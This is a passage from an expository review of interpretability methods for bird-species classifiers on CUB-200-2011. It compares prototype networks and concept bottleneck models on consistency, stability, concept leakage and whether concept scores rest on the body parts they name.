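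The DINOv2 results contradict it more clearly. Changing the backbone raised ProtoPNet's accuracy by 9 points but left hardly any of its prototypes consistent. With three prototypes per species, its consistency was 0.8% and its accuracy 88.5%. In Zhu and colleagues' examples, most of its prototypes land on the background. In a vision transformer, even a background patch can carry information about the bird. The loophole in the stability score may explain why ProtoPNet and its deformable version look fairly stable here.

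Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of their model one at a time. The *distinctiveness* column shows how little the boxes of a species' prototypes overlap (100% means no overlap).

| Version | Consistency | Stability | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 66.4% | 83.0% | 96.7% | 91.0% |
| Without the patch–prototype loss | 55.6% | 77.7% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Without fine-tuning the backbone | 63.7% | 83.4% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
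| Without removing background patches | 28.4% | 82.3% | 92.7% | 64.3% |
| Without limits on the clusters | 4.1% | 75.5% | 49.5% | 9.3% |

The patch–prototype loss pulls each patch towards its own prototype and away from the species' other prototypes. Without it, consistency fell by almost 11 points and accuracy by only 0.2. Leaving out the fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 13 points and consistency by less than 3. Accuracy is therefore a poor proxy for consistency. Stability was above 75% even in the last version, which misclassified more than nine in ten birds, so a high stability score means little on its own.

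*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) separates the two in another way, by splitting the last layer of a trained classifier into prototypes without changing its predictions. The paper reports consistency scores 3.8 to 9.4 points above those of earlier models on four backbones, so explanations can become more consistent without the classifier learning anything new. The comparison used the base version of EvalProtoPNet, which had scored 52.9% with ResNet-34, well below the full model's 70.6%.

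A model can also score high on consistency when its prototypes repeat each other. With three prototypes per species, EvalProtoPNet scored 67.8% for consistency but only 25.7% for distinctiveness, which means its prototypes often covered the same area. A model whose prototypes all covered the head would have perfect consistency, but its explanations would leave out the wings and tail.

### Does competition between parts help?

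None of these prototype networks uses slots, but some include a similar kind of competition. Zhu and colleagues assign each patch to only one prototype of its species and require the prototypes to share the patches about equally. The last version in the ablation table omits both constraints. Its consistency and accuracy both fell sharply, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of competition on explanations.

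Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) use a more direct form of competition in *OPAL*. Their model has five prototypes per species, and all the prototypes compete for each image position through a softmax, much as slots compete for a patch. On CUB, it reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for the same ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone without prototypes. It ranked second in both consistency and stability among the prototype models they compared.

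Removing the competition lowered OPAL's accuracy on CUB to 82.0%. On two datasets of pets and dogs, removing it raised accuracy by 0.4 and 0.3 points, but Carretero and colleagues kept it because the prototypes became more redundant without it. Competition therefore seems to make prototypes more distinct. It is less clear whether competition also makes them more consistent, because OPAL differs from the other models in several ways, including prototype directions that don't change during training.

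### Why one model gets different scores

The number of prototypes can affect consistency even when the formula and backbone stay the same. With DINOv2 ViT-B, TesNet's consistency was 36.3% with three prototypes per species and 58.6% with five, while its accuracy hardly changed. The choice between these settings could put TesNet far behind a competitor or almost level with it.

Schlinge and colleagues changed the measurement itself when they tested ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on CUB:

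- They located each prototype by tracing its similarity score back through the network to the pixels, instead of enlarging the similarity map.
- They included only the five most active prototypes in each photograph, because a user would see only a few.
- They averaged how often the box contained each part, with no 80% threshold.

Consistency was low for all three models, though slightly higher for PIP-Net. PIP-Net looked much better in its original paper, which used a measure called purity. Purity is calculated from only the ten training images that match a prototype most closely, so it leaves out weaker matches, where the prototype is more likely to match a different part.

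Averaging can change the meaning of the score as well as its size. A prototype whose box contains only the beak in every photograph easily passes Huang and colleagues' test. If Schlinge and colleagues' average covers all 15 parts, this prototype scores 1/15, or 6.7%, the same as prototype B in the earlier example, which moves between the wing, belly and tail. If the average covers only parts that occur at least once, the beak prototype scores 100% and B scores 33%. The published formula allows either reading, so a low score is hard to interpret.

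Scores with the same name can also measure different things. Alehdaghi and colleagues use "stability" for how similar a model's concepts are when it learns them from different subsets of the data. Their 67% for PCMNet does not measure the effect of image noise, so it is not comparable with the stability scores above.

### What CIFAR-100 can test

CIFAR-100 has no part labels, so the part-based scores can't be computed on it, and most other datasets lack them too. Of the five datasets Carretero and colleagues used, only CUB has part labels. Schlinge and colleagues used four datasets and could measure part consistency only on CUB.

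Part labels alone would not be enough to evaluate the Concept-Centric Transformer's explanations. The model receives a single input vector per image, so its attention has no image positions to compare with the labels.

Researchers could still test class agreement on CIFAR-100, and they could test a simpler form of stability by adding noise and checking whether the leading concept changes. Schlinge and colleagues ran similar tests on all their datasets. They altered the brightness, colour and sharpness of the images and recorded how the prototypes' scores and ranks changed. PIP-Net was the most robust, as expected, because it is trained to match two altered views of the same image to the same prototype.

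### How to compare slots and bottlenecks directly

A fair comparison on CUB would include a Concept-Centric Transformer, a Concept Transformer, a joint concept bottleneck and a concept embedding model, all trained under the same conditions.

The two transformers compute an attention value for each patch and part concept, but standard bottlenecks do not. Researchers would therefore need a method of locating evidence that works for every model. They could cover small areas of the photograph in turn and record where doing so lowers a concept's score or relevance the most. This method would also test the Concept-Centric Transformer better than its own attention map, which may not show where its slots gather information.

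The same photographs could then provide all three measurements:

- For class agreement, count how often two photographs of a species share their leading concepts. Pairs with different image-level labels need a separate count, because birds of one species that look different, like the black terns, should get different explanations.
- For part consistency, find the part on which a concept's evidence falls most often and report the average share of photographs in which it does. Boxes placed at random on the bird would show how high this share is by chance.
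- For stability, add the same noise for every model and leave out cases where the evidence was on the background to begin with.

The main comparison should use only photographs that all the models label correctly. Otherwise, a more accurate model could seem more consistent simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

*Tell me why* (2025) adapts both of Huang and colleagues' scores to FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds with precise part annotations, so researchers can repeat the test with more reliable labels. It also measures how much of a prediction the displayed prototypes account for, since a user learns little from a consistent explanation that covers only a small part of the evidence. A concept called "red wing" could still pass all these tests if it always highlighted the tail, so checking that the name is accurate requires a separate measure, such as concept trustworthiness.

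## How much of the accuracy on birds can the concepts account for?

A model can give consistent explanations and still identify a bird from information that the explanations leave out. This leakage can occur either because the concept scores contain information about the class that their names don't express, or because the label head also receives unnamed hidden features.

### How concept scores can encode the class

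Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate leakage with cats and dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, so the concepts "fur" and "tail" can't distinguish them. But a bottleneck can learn to give the two animals slightly different scores, as in this table of invented numbers:

| Photograph | Fur | Tail | Cat total: 50 × fur − 50 × tail | Dog total: 50 × tail − 50 × fur |
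|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1 | −1 |
| Dog | 0.95 | 0.97 | −1 | 1 |

The model gives the right animal a probability of 88%, but a person reading the concept scores would learn only that both animals have fur and a tail. Joint training encourages this because the small difference in scores lowers the label loss from 0.69 to 0.13 and raises the concept loss by only 0.02, compared with a score of 0.97 for both concepts.

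It also makes corrections unreliable. If a user confirms that the dog has fur and changes the fur score from 0.95 to 1, the totals become 1.5 for cat and −1.5 for dog. The correction is accurate, but the model now predicts "cat" with a probability of 95%.

Leakage can happen even without joint training, which early work blamed for it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network to score the concepts "is 4" and "is 5", for which the right answer was now always no. Using only these two scores, a second network told odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores still varied from image to image, following the main differences between the digits.

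Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In another of their tests, three yes-or-no concepts determined the label, but the bottleneck had only two of them. A network given the true values of those two scored 0.875 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, so its two concept scores must have contained information about the third concept.

A common remedy is a hard bottleneck, which passes on a yes or no for each concept instead of a graded score. Havasi and colleagues compared hard and soft bottlenecks on CUB-200-2011, using the class-level labels. Their measure of concept accuracy counts a photograph as correct only if all 112 concepts are right, which is stricter than the usual average.

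| Bottleneck | All 112 concepts right | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, *λ* = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, *λ* = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The joint model with *λ* = 0.01 classified the species correctly in 82.1% of photographs but almost never predicted all of a photograph's concepts correctly. Koh and colleagues used the same *λ* and found a slightly lower concept error for the joint model than for the independent one. The two groups may have scaled the concept loss differently.

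The autoregressive model predicts the concepts one at a time, taking its earlier answers into account. It nearly matched the joint models' label accuracy without passing on graded scores. But the hard models also had the advantages of longer training, with 150 or 200 passes through the data instead of 60, and a label head with two layers instead of one. The ordinary hard bottleneck learns its concepts the same way as the independent soft one, so its 20-point lead in concept accuracy probably comes from the longer training.

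### Looking up the concepts from the species

The autoregressive model got all the concepts right in 81.4% of photographs and the species right in 81.7%. The two figures would probably be this close if the model recognised the species first and then listed the concepts that go with it, but their closeness doesn't prove that it works this way.

Saralajew and colleagues point out that class-level labels make this shortcut possible. All photographs of a species have the same 112 labels, so a model could proceed as follows:

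1. Recognise the species from any available evidence.
2. Look up the species in a table of class-level labels.
3. Output those labels as concept scores.

When the model gets the species right, it also gets all 112 concepts right, even those the photograph doesn't show. A wrong species lowers concept accuracy only slightly. If the model recognises 80% of the birds and confuses the rest with species that differ in 10 concepts, its concept accuracy is still 98.2%, although it never checks the photograph for any of the concepts. A real network can do this without an actual table, because its concept layer can learn to connect features typical of a species with all of that species' labels.

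The rounded scores of a hard bottleneck don't prevent this, since the pattern of present and absent concepts is enough to identify the species.

The class-level labels match the workers' judgments of individual photographs about 82% of the time, so a model that reproduced every judgment would have a concept accuracy of about 82% when scored against the class-level labels. The joint bottleneck and the concept embedding model that Saralajew and colleagues trained on these labels both reached about 95%.

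Workers' uncertainty explains little of the disagreement. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the judgments marked "definite", about 55% of them, agreement rose to just 84%. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the class-level label marks as absent. Hidden body parts usually cause the opposite disagreement, so they are not the main cause either. They are still common enough to affect other research. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), a user study, included only bird photographs in which all the relevant body parts were clearly visible.

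A model that looks at each bird could score above 82%, because some disagreements are the workers' mistakes. Models trained on the image-level labels matched those labels 80% of the time and the class-level labels 84% of the time. This may be because random mistakes by individual workers partly cancel out in training, or because the models also learn what is typical of a species. Still, the reported concept accuracy of 95% is far higher, which suggests that much of it comes from recognising species.

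### How well do the true concepts predict the species?

Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the image-level concept labels without the photographs, which gives an estimate of how well the recorded concepts predict the species. The best one, a small neural network, reached 37.5% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. The type of classifier mattered little: with the judgments marked "not visible" left out, a linear classifier reached 32.5%, boosted decision trees 36.0% and the neural network again 37.5%. Keeping only the "definite" judgments lowered accuracy because it removed too much information.

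Many bottlenecks reach 70% or more, about twice the 37.5%. But concept scores could exceed 37.5% without leakage. Each judgment comes from one non-expert, and a score of 0.6 for "red wing" can describe a reddish wing better than a yes or no can. The classifiers also had only about 24 training photographs per species. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as the centre of a rough range. Accuracy far above it may come from visual evidence that the workers' labels missed or from leakage, and further tests are needed to tell which.

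### What do the displayed scores leave out?

In one such test, Saralajew and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the species from the concept scores a user would see. They subtracted each probe's accuracy from the model's accuracy and called the difference the *bypass gap*. A large gap suggests that the model uses information that isn't in its displayed scores.

| Model and concept labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Bypass gap | Probe on rounded scores |
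|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embeddings, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 points | 69.5% |
| Joint bottleneck, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 points | 68.5% |
| Concept embeddings, image-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 points | 38.8% |
| Joint bottleneck, image-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 point | 52.1% |

The gap for concept embeddings was 7.2 points with class-level labels and 15.3 points with image-level labels. This model's label head receives a vector for each concept, not just a score, so the missing information could be in the vectors. A probe trained on the vectors reached 75.0% with class-level labels and 68.6% with image-level labels, close to the model's own accuracy, which confirmed that the information is there. This result also makes it unlikely that the gaps arise only because linear probes are too weak.

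The joint bottleneck's gap of 3.6 points is harder to explain, because its label head can't bypass the concept scores if it receives nothing else. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may come from training the head together with the network but training the probe afterwards. The 7.2-point gap for concept embeddings could include a similar error. The 15.3-point gap is stronger evidence, because the joint bottleneck's gap with the same labels was only 1.0 point.

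The last column shows how much the exact values of the scores matter. With class-level labels, rounding every score to present or absent hardly changed the accuracy, so the probe can predict the species almost as well from just which concepts are present. With image-level labels, rounding lowered the accuracy by more than 13 points for the embedding model and by 5 for the joint bottleneck. Even after rounding, the joint bottleneck's scores predicted the species better than the workers' own judgments did (52.1% against 37.5%). This difference could come from leakage or from better perception of the birds, and the probe can't distinguish between the two.

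Saralajew and colleagues also tested a lookup in the opposite direction. They rounded the embedding model's concept scores for each photograph and found the species whose class-level labels differed from them on the fewest concepts. This gave the correct species for 70.5% of the photographs without a trained label head. On average, the rounded scores differed from the nearest species' labels on only about four of the 112 concepts.

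### How much of the photograph does a concept score use?

A score for "curved beak" should need only the area around the beak, but in most backbones almost the whole photograph can influence every feature. The area that can influence a feature is its *receptive field*. If the receptive field covers the whole bird, the model can recognise the species from the bird's shape and colours and infer the beak from the species.

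Saralajew and colleagues tested this by shrinking the receptive field. They cropped the photographs to the bird and resized them to 224 by 224 pixels. They used a ResNet-50 backbone for the wide receptive field and BagNet, a network whose features each depend on one small square of the image, for the narrower ones. For each concept, the model compared every square with a learned vector and used the best match as the score. It learned only from class-level concept labels. A linear probe then predicted the species from the concept scores alone.

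| Backbone | Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Restricting the features to squares of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the image, lowered label accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet-50's scores came from outside such small areas. The ResNet-50 reached 72% even though its concept scores were trained without species labels. Class-level concept labels and features that draw on a large area of the image are therefore enough to put a lot of species information into the scores.

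Not all the lost accuracy was leakage, though. Concept accuracy also fell, which shows that the narrower models lost useful evidence too. A bird's shape or wing pattern may not fit into a small square.

Saralajew and colleagues also point out that BagNet-33's 43% is close to the 37.5% from the workers' judgments, but the 43% comes from class-level labels and the 37.5% from image-level labels. With image-level labels, BagNet-33 reached only 25%, which is 12.5 points below the workers' figure. Limiting the model to small squares doesn't guarantee that it uses the right evidence either, since many of its scores for wings and tails depended on the bird's head.

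Joint training added species information to the concept scores even with small squares. When the BagNet-33 model also learned from the species labels, the probe's accuracy at identifying species rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. The tests didn't cover every combination, and the backbones also differ in other ways, so the sweep shows where species information can enter but not exactly how much of the accuracy comes from each source.

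The length of the feature vector is another possible source. An ordinary concept score is a dot product, which can be written as

score = length of feature vector × length of concept vector × cosine of the angle between them

Only the angle measures how well the image matches the concept. A longer feature vector strengthens all the scores. In a standard bottleneck, the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths, concept accuracy hardly changed, but label accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. Not every design needs length, since the ResNet-50 model in the table reached 72% using only the angle, with a separate feature vector for each concept.

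### Measuring leakage as information

Accuracy gaps depend on the classifier and the number of classes. Information theory offers a more general measure. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

leakage = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

Here *y* is the class, *c* the true concepts and *ĉ* the predicted scores. *H* is the uncertainty about the class that remains when the quantities after the bar are known. The difference is the information about the class that the scores add to the true concepts.

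To estimate leakage, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores. Their estimate is the first classifier's average of −log *p* minus the second's, where *p* is the probability a classifier gives the right class. If the first always gives the right class 25% and the second 50%, leakage is log 4 − log 2 = 0.69 nats, or one bit.

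On artificial data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell with the leakage. But their size depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which a true amount of information cannot be. Boosted decision trees gave the most reliable results.

The formula cannot detect leakage on the usual version of CUB. Each species has its own combination of class-level labels, so the true concepts fully determine the species. Both terms are then zero, whatever the scores contain. To detect leakage, researchers have to use image-level labels or leave out some of the concepts.

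A measure called LEAK, from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), uses parts of the concept list. It compares how well two linear classifiers predict the class from the same few concepts, one using the concepts' true labels and the other their predicted scores. LEAK is zero if the classifier using predicted scores never does better.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage more narrowly, as only what soft scores add to hard ones. This definition would exclude a species lookup that survives rounding.

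On CIFAR-100, Park instead shuffled the concept labels among the training images. The shuffled labels no longer describe the images, so a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than guessing. Park found no sign of leakage in the latent class model but strong leakage in the label-free bottleneck, whose label head uses graded scores.

### Can leakage be useful?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers shouldn't try to remove all leakage. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, and a strict bottleneck can't make up for a missing concept. The choice is then between a model that leaks and one that is often wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the development of concept embedding models, calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions:

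- *Sufficiency*: the unnamed part of the model's representation contains the information about the label that the concepts lack.
- *Localization*: the information about each concept is in the part that changes when a user corrects that concept.

To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty for predicting the wrong label when all the concepts are set to their true values. This trains the label head to combine correct concepts with the unnamed information, rather than predict without the concepts.

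The main test used CUB with only 22 concepts from 7 of the 28 groups. A hybrid bottleneck, whose label head received the 22 concept scores and 500 unnamed numbers, reached 73.3% label accuracy with the new penalty. An independent bottleneck with little leakage reached 47.6%. The two models' concept scores were about equally good, and the hybrid model gained more from corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage can make corrections useless. Without the penalty, several leaky models, including the hybrid, stopped improving when a user corrected their concepts. With all 112 concepts, the same models responded to corrections, some only slightly.

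To check whether the hybrid model used concepts sensibly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared its five largest label-head weights for each species with those of the independent bottleneck. On average, 4.3 of the five matched. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starts shared 4.5, and a hybrid trained without the penalty shared 2.0 with the independent bottleneck.

But large weights don't necessarily decide the label. A hundred unnamed numbers, each with a value of 1 and a weight of 0.1, add 10 to a species' total, while a concept with a score of 1 and a weight of 4 adds 4. The unnamed numbers also matter for accuracy. In at least a quarter of the photographs, the hybrid model got the species right and the independent bottleneck didn't, although their concept scores were similar in quality.

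Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict bottleneck can't explain more when concepts are missing. This is true for explaining the bird's species, but less so for explaining the model's prediction. A strict bottleneck may predict the wrong species, but its concept scores fully determine that prediction. In the hybrid model, a user can't tell from the scores whether the concepts or the unnamed numbers determined the label. Which model is better depends on whether the user mainly needs the right species or a way to check the reasoning.

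The argument also applies less directly to the usual CUB benchmark, where class-level labels alone distinguish every species, so a model needs no leakage. With image-level labels, some leakage may be justified. Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be benign, but want researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

### What can a lead of a few points mean?

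The probe results show that a more accurate model does not necessarily display more informative concept scores. With class-level labels, the embedding model's 4.3-point lead over the joint bottleneck shrank to 0.7 points when probes predicted the species from the displayed scores alone, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. With image-level labels, the embedding model's lead was larger, but probes were about 5 points less accurate with its displayed scores than with the joint bottleneck's.

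A few extra points of accuracy on CUB can therefore come from better concept scores, but also from hidden vectors, a wider view of the photograph or joint training. Label accuracy doesn't show which of these is the cause, and concept accuracy doesn't help much when the concept labels are class-level. Saralajew and colleagues recommend reporting, alongside the model's accuracy, the accuracy of a probe on the concept scores and how well the true concept labels predict the class. Their figures come from one dataset and one list of 112 concepts, so the gaps may differ in size elsewhere.

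The Concept-Centric Transformer is only slightly more accurate than the Concept Transformer on birds, so the source of its lead needs checking. A probe trained on each model's relevances would show whether the new model's explanations contain more information about the species or whether its lead comes from the weights that change with each photograph.

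## Does a concept score depend on the part it names, and can a design enforce that?

A probe can show that a "red wing" score carries information about the species, but not whether the score came from the wing. A score is *grounded* if it depends on the part its concept names. Researchers test this by looking for the area of the photograph that most influenced the score, or by hiding or altering the part and checking whether the score changes.

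### Finding the evidence behind a score

Early checks used saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel affects a score. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) showed these maps for bird concepts like wing pattern and leg colour. Saralajew and colleagues describe the maps as covering the whole bird instead of the wing or the leg. A few examples can show that this happens, but not how often.

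Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the check into a number, the *concept trustworthiness score*. Like the consistency score for prototypes, it uses the body-part positions in CUB-200-2011:

1. Crop the photograph to the bird and resize it, so that all birds have about the same size.
2. Map the positions that raised the concept's score. Most bottlenecks provide no such map, so Grad-CAM, a method based on gradients, estimates one.
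3. Draw a box of fixed size around the map's highest point.
4. Check whether the part that the concept names is inside the box.
5. Average the results over all photographs that contain the concept, and then over all concepts.

Suppose the box contains the wing in three of four photographs for "red wing", and the eye in one of four for "black eye". The model's score is then (75% + 25%) / 2 = 50%.

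In one example from Huang and colleagues, a standard bottleneck gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%, but the map peaked on the bird's underside. When they removed the head from the photograph, the probability fell only to 82.7%. Saralajew and colleagues report that most concepts of standard bottlenecks failed the test on all eight backbones.

Huang and colleagues suspect that average pooling causes the problem. A standard bottleneck averages the features of all image positions before it scores any concept, which mixes features of the wing with those of the belly and the background. Their model, ProtoCBM, compares each position with learned prototypes, as ProtoPNet does, and computes concept scores from the best matches. Extra losses keep the deep features aligned with the positions in the image. Training uses no part positions.

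Zhu and colleagues later measured trustworthiness on a vision transformer, DINOv2 ViT-B, and adapted their own prototype model to predict concepts.

| Bottleneck | Trustworthiness | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.6% | 90.1% |
| ProtoCBM | 46.0% | 87.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues' model, five prototypes per species | 47.0% | 88.2% |

The most accurate model had the lowest grounding score. Using prototypes tripled that score and lowered accuracy by two to three points, but the box still missed the named part more than half the time.

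A larger comparison from November 2026, *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues), ranks the models differently. It tested twelve existing bottlenecks on CUB with a CLIP ViT-L/14 backbone. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Trustworthiness | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential bottleneck | 56.2% | 79.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 53.1% | 57.1% |
| Concept embeddings | 47.2% | 79.6% |
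| Post-hoc, example images | 36.5% | 82.5% |
| Label-free | 34.3% | 76.1% |
| ProtoCBM | 27.6% | 85.6% |
| VLG-CBM | 22.4% | 78.1% |

Here ProtoCBM scored lower than the standard bottlenecks it was meant to improve on. The two studies use different backbones, boxes and ways of computing the maps, so a trustworthiness score means little outside the study that produced it. VLG-CBM came last of all twelve. Its concept labels come from a detector, but its training doesn't require a concept's score to depend on the image region inside the detected box.

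The box in this version is 90 by 90 pixels and only has to touch the named part to count as a hit. If the input images are 224 pixels wide, as is usual for this backbone, the box covers about a sixth of the image. On a small bird, a peak on the breast could count as a hit for the throat. Yan and colleagues therefore call their score an upper bound on how often the peak lies on the part itself.

### The head stands in for wings and tails

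Grad-CAM only estimates where a score came from. Saralajew and colleagues could trace each score exactly in their BagNet-33 model, because each concept score depends on a single 33-by-33-pixel square. They checked whether that square was close to the named part, meaning within 15% of the diagonal of the box around the bird. They included only photographs in which the part was visible and the model had correctly predicted the concept.

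With class-level labels, the square was in the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. Scores for the body, wings and tail came mostly from the head. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the same model on image-level labels, the share fell to 59% for the head and rose to 46% for the body. It remained low for tails and legs, at 8% and 4%.

The difference comes from the labels. With class-level labels, a model can infer the wing colour from the species, and on many birds the head identifies the species best. Image-level wing labels vary within a species, which weakens this shortcut but doesn't remove it. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the square was closer to the named part than to another part with the same attribute, such as a second black part. It was closer in 56.9% of cases with image-level labels and 51.9% with class-level labels,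 compared with about 50% by chance.

This makes corrections less meaningful. A user sees that the wing is red and raises the score for red wings. But if that score actually measured the bird's head, the label head learned to treat it as evidence about the bird's head, and the corrected value now describes the wing instead. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test corrections, so how much harm this does is still unknown.

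### Hiding or changing the part

*Masking* tests whether a concept score depends on the part it names more directly than finding the peak of a map, which doesn't prove dependence. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman et al., 2024) defines two measures. *Relevant masking* measures how much the prediction for a concept changes when its own region is hidden, and *irrelevant masking* measures how much it changes when the region of an unrelated concept is hidden. A grounded model should have a high value for relevant masking and a low value for irrelevant masking.

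Masking is a compromise between two other tests in the same paper. One searches for the change outside a concept's region that most alters the concept's prediction, but this can produce images unlike any real photograph. The other uses only realistic changes, but finding them requires a large dataset.

Saralajew and colleagues report that masking regions of CUB images changed the concept accuracy of concept embeddings and of a probabilistic bottleneck by at most 3.5 points, whether or not the hidden region was relevant. Accuracy can miss large changes in a score, since one that falls from 0.95 to 0.55 still counts as "present". But the scores themselves also changed little in a 2025 study by Jeon and colleagues, where label-free bottlenecks kept 87–90% of a concept's score after its region was deleted.

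Saralajew and colleagues blurred the named part and measured how much the concept score dropped. They compared this drop with the drops from blurring a random area and from blurring an unrelated part. Both models in the table learned from class-level labels.

| | BagNet-33 model | Concept embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Possible scores | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Drop when the named part is blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
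| Difference from a random area | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| Difference from an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Photograph–concept pairs in which the predicted species changed | 29.1% | 19.4% |

Blurring the part a concept names hardly changed the embedding model's scores, and blurring an unrelated part lowered them almost as much. Yet the blur changed the predicted species in nearly a fifth of cases. The blur can change the concept vectors that the label head uses while leaving the displayed scores nearly the same, so a user reading those scores couldn't tell why the prediction had changed.

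The drop of 0.034 may be small partly because it is measured in probability. A probability close to 1 barely changes even when the raw score behind it falls considerably. For example, if the raw score falls from 5 to 3, the probability falls from 0.993 to 0.953, a drop of 0.04. The concept layer may therefore respond more than the change in probability indicates, although the user sees only the probability.

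The BagNet-33 model's larger drop doesn't prove grounding either. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, but blurring the right part for other concepts lowered their scores by only 0.135. These scores depend on a small area of the image, but that area is often not the part the concept names.

A blurred photograph also looks unnatural, which can change a score for reasons unrelated to the concept. SUB, a benchmark that Bader and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the part instead of hiding it, using generated bird images in which one attribute has been swapped for another. If an image showed a black tern with red wings, a model that infers concepts from the species would still predict black wings, whereas a model that uses the wings' appearance would predict red ones. Bader and colleagues found that concept bottlenecks often fail to identify the right concepts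 in such images. Generated birds may differ from photographs in other ways, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model inferred the concept from the species.

### PF-CBM: one vector for each body part

Ramachandram's bottleneck, called PF-CBM for "part-factorized", restricts what each concept can read. It has 12 learned part queries, one each for the beak, wing, tail and so on, and it works as follows:

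1. A frozen DINOv3 backbone turns the photograph into a grid of 32 by 32 patches.
2. A small network gives every patch a value between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to the bird. This value is the *gate*.
3. Each part query compares itself with every patch. The match is

match = (query · key) / √*d* + log(gate) − distance² / (2*σ*²)

4. A softmax over the patches turns the matches into attention, and the attention-weighted average of the patches becomes the part's vector.
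5. A fixed table assigns 293 of the 312 attributes to one part each. "Black wing" reads only the wing vector. The other 19 attributes describe the bird's size and shape and read a vector for the whole bird.
6. A linear label head predicts the species from the 312 concept probabilities.

The last term of the match, the *spatial prior*, measures how far a patch is from the part's usual location. The spread *σ* starts at 5 patches, so the prior initially multiplies the weight of a patch 5 steps from that location by 0.61, and the weight of one 15 steps away by 0.01. Without the prior, the part queries tend to gather near the middle of the bird because, unlike slots, they don't compete for patches.

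Ramachandram calls the grounding structural because no training can make a wing concept use the beak vector as input. This guarantee covers only the route from the part vector to the concept score, not what goes into the vector. The wing query may attend to the head, and in a vision transformer even a patch on the wing contains information from the rest of the photograph.

An extra loss therefore pulls the centre of each query's attention towards the part's true position, which CUB provides. Ramachandram varied how many training photographs included these positions. *Pointing accuracy* is how often the patch with the most attention lies within one patch of the correct part. A randomly chosen patch would meet this criterion less than 1% of the time.

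| Training photographs with part positions | Pointing accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 269 | 65.6% | 88.8% |
| 1,348 | 68.6% | 88.8% |
| All 5,394 | 70.4% | 88.9% |

Without part positions, the queries spread out but rarely found the right parts, so the design alone does not produce the grounding. With positions for just 27 photographs, the model reached three quarters of its final pointing accuracy, which is useful for anyone who can't label a whole dataset. Automatically generated part positions worked less well, reaching 21.4% at best, partly because some of the supposed parts were branches or fences.

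Grounding the model in part positions during training raised label accuracy by 2.5 points. Without any positions, the model reached 86.4%, compared with 88.95% for the fully supervised baseline, so the table doesn't support the claim in Ramachandram's summary that accuracy stays within a point of that baseline.

A model can point to the right parts of a bird and still produce scores that reflect more than the concepts they name. Ramachandram's jointly trained model pointed more accurately than the sequential one (70.8% against 64.2%), but its scores contained about twice as much information about the species. When Ramachandram corrupted half the concepts at random, the sequential model's accuracy almost collapsed, while the joint model lost hardly any because it could still use the exact values of its scores. A score can also be wrong even when the attention is on the correct part. This happened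 for three concepts in a photograph of a Tennessee warbler, each with a false value predicted at a probability of at least 0.97.

### EA-CBM: training the maps and the response

Yan and colleagues supervise the concept maps directly. In their model, EA-CBM, each concept has one map with a value for every image position. The concept score is the average of that map, so the map shows how much each position added to the score. They train the last block of the CLIP backbone along with the concepts.

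Three losses use the annotated regions:

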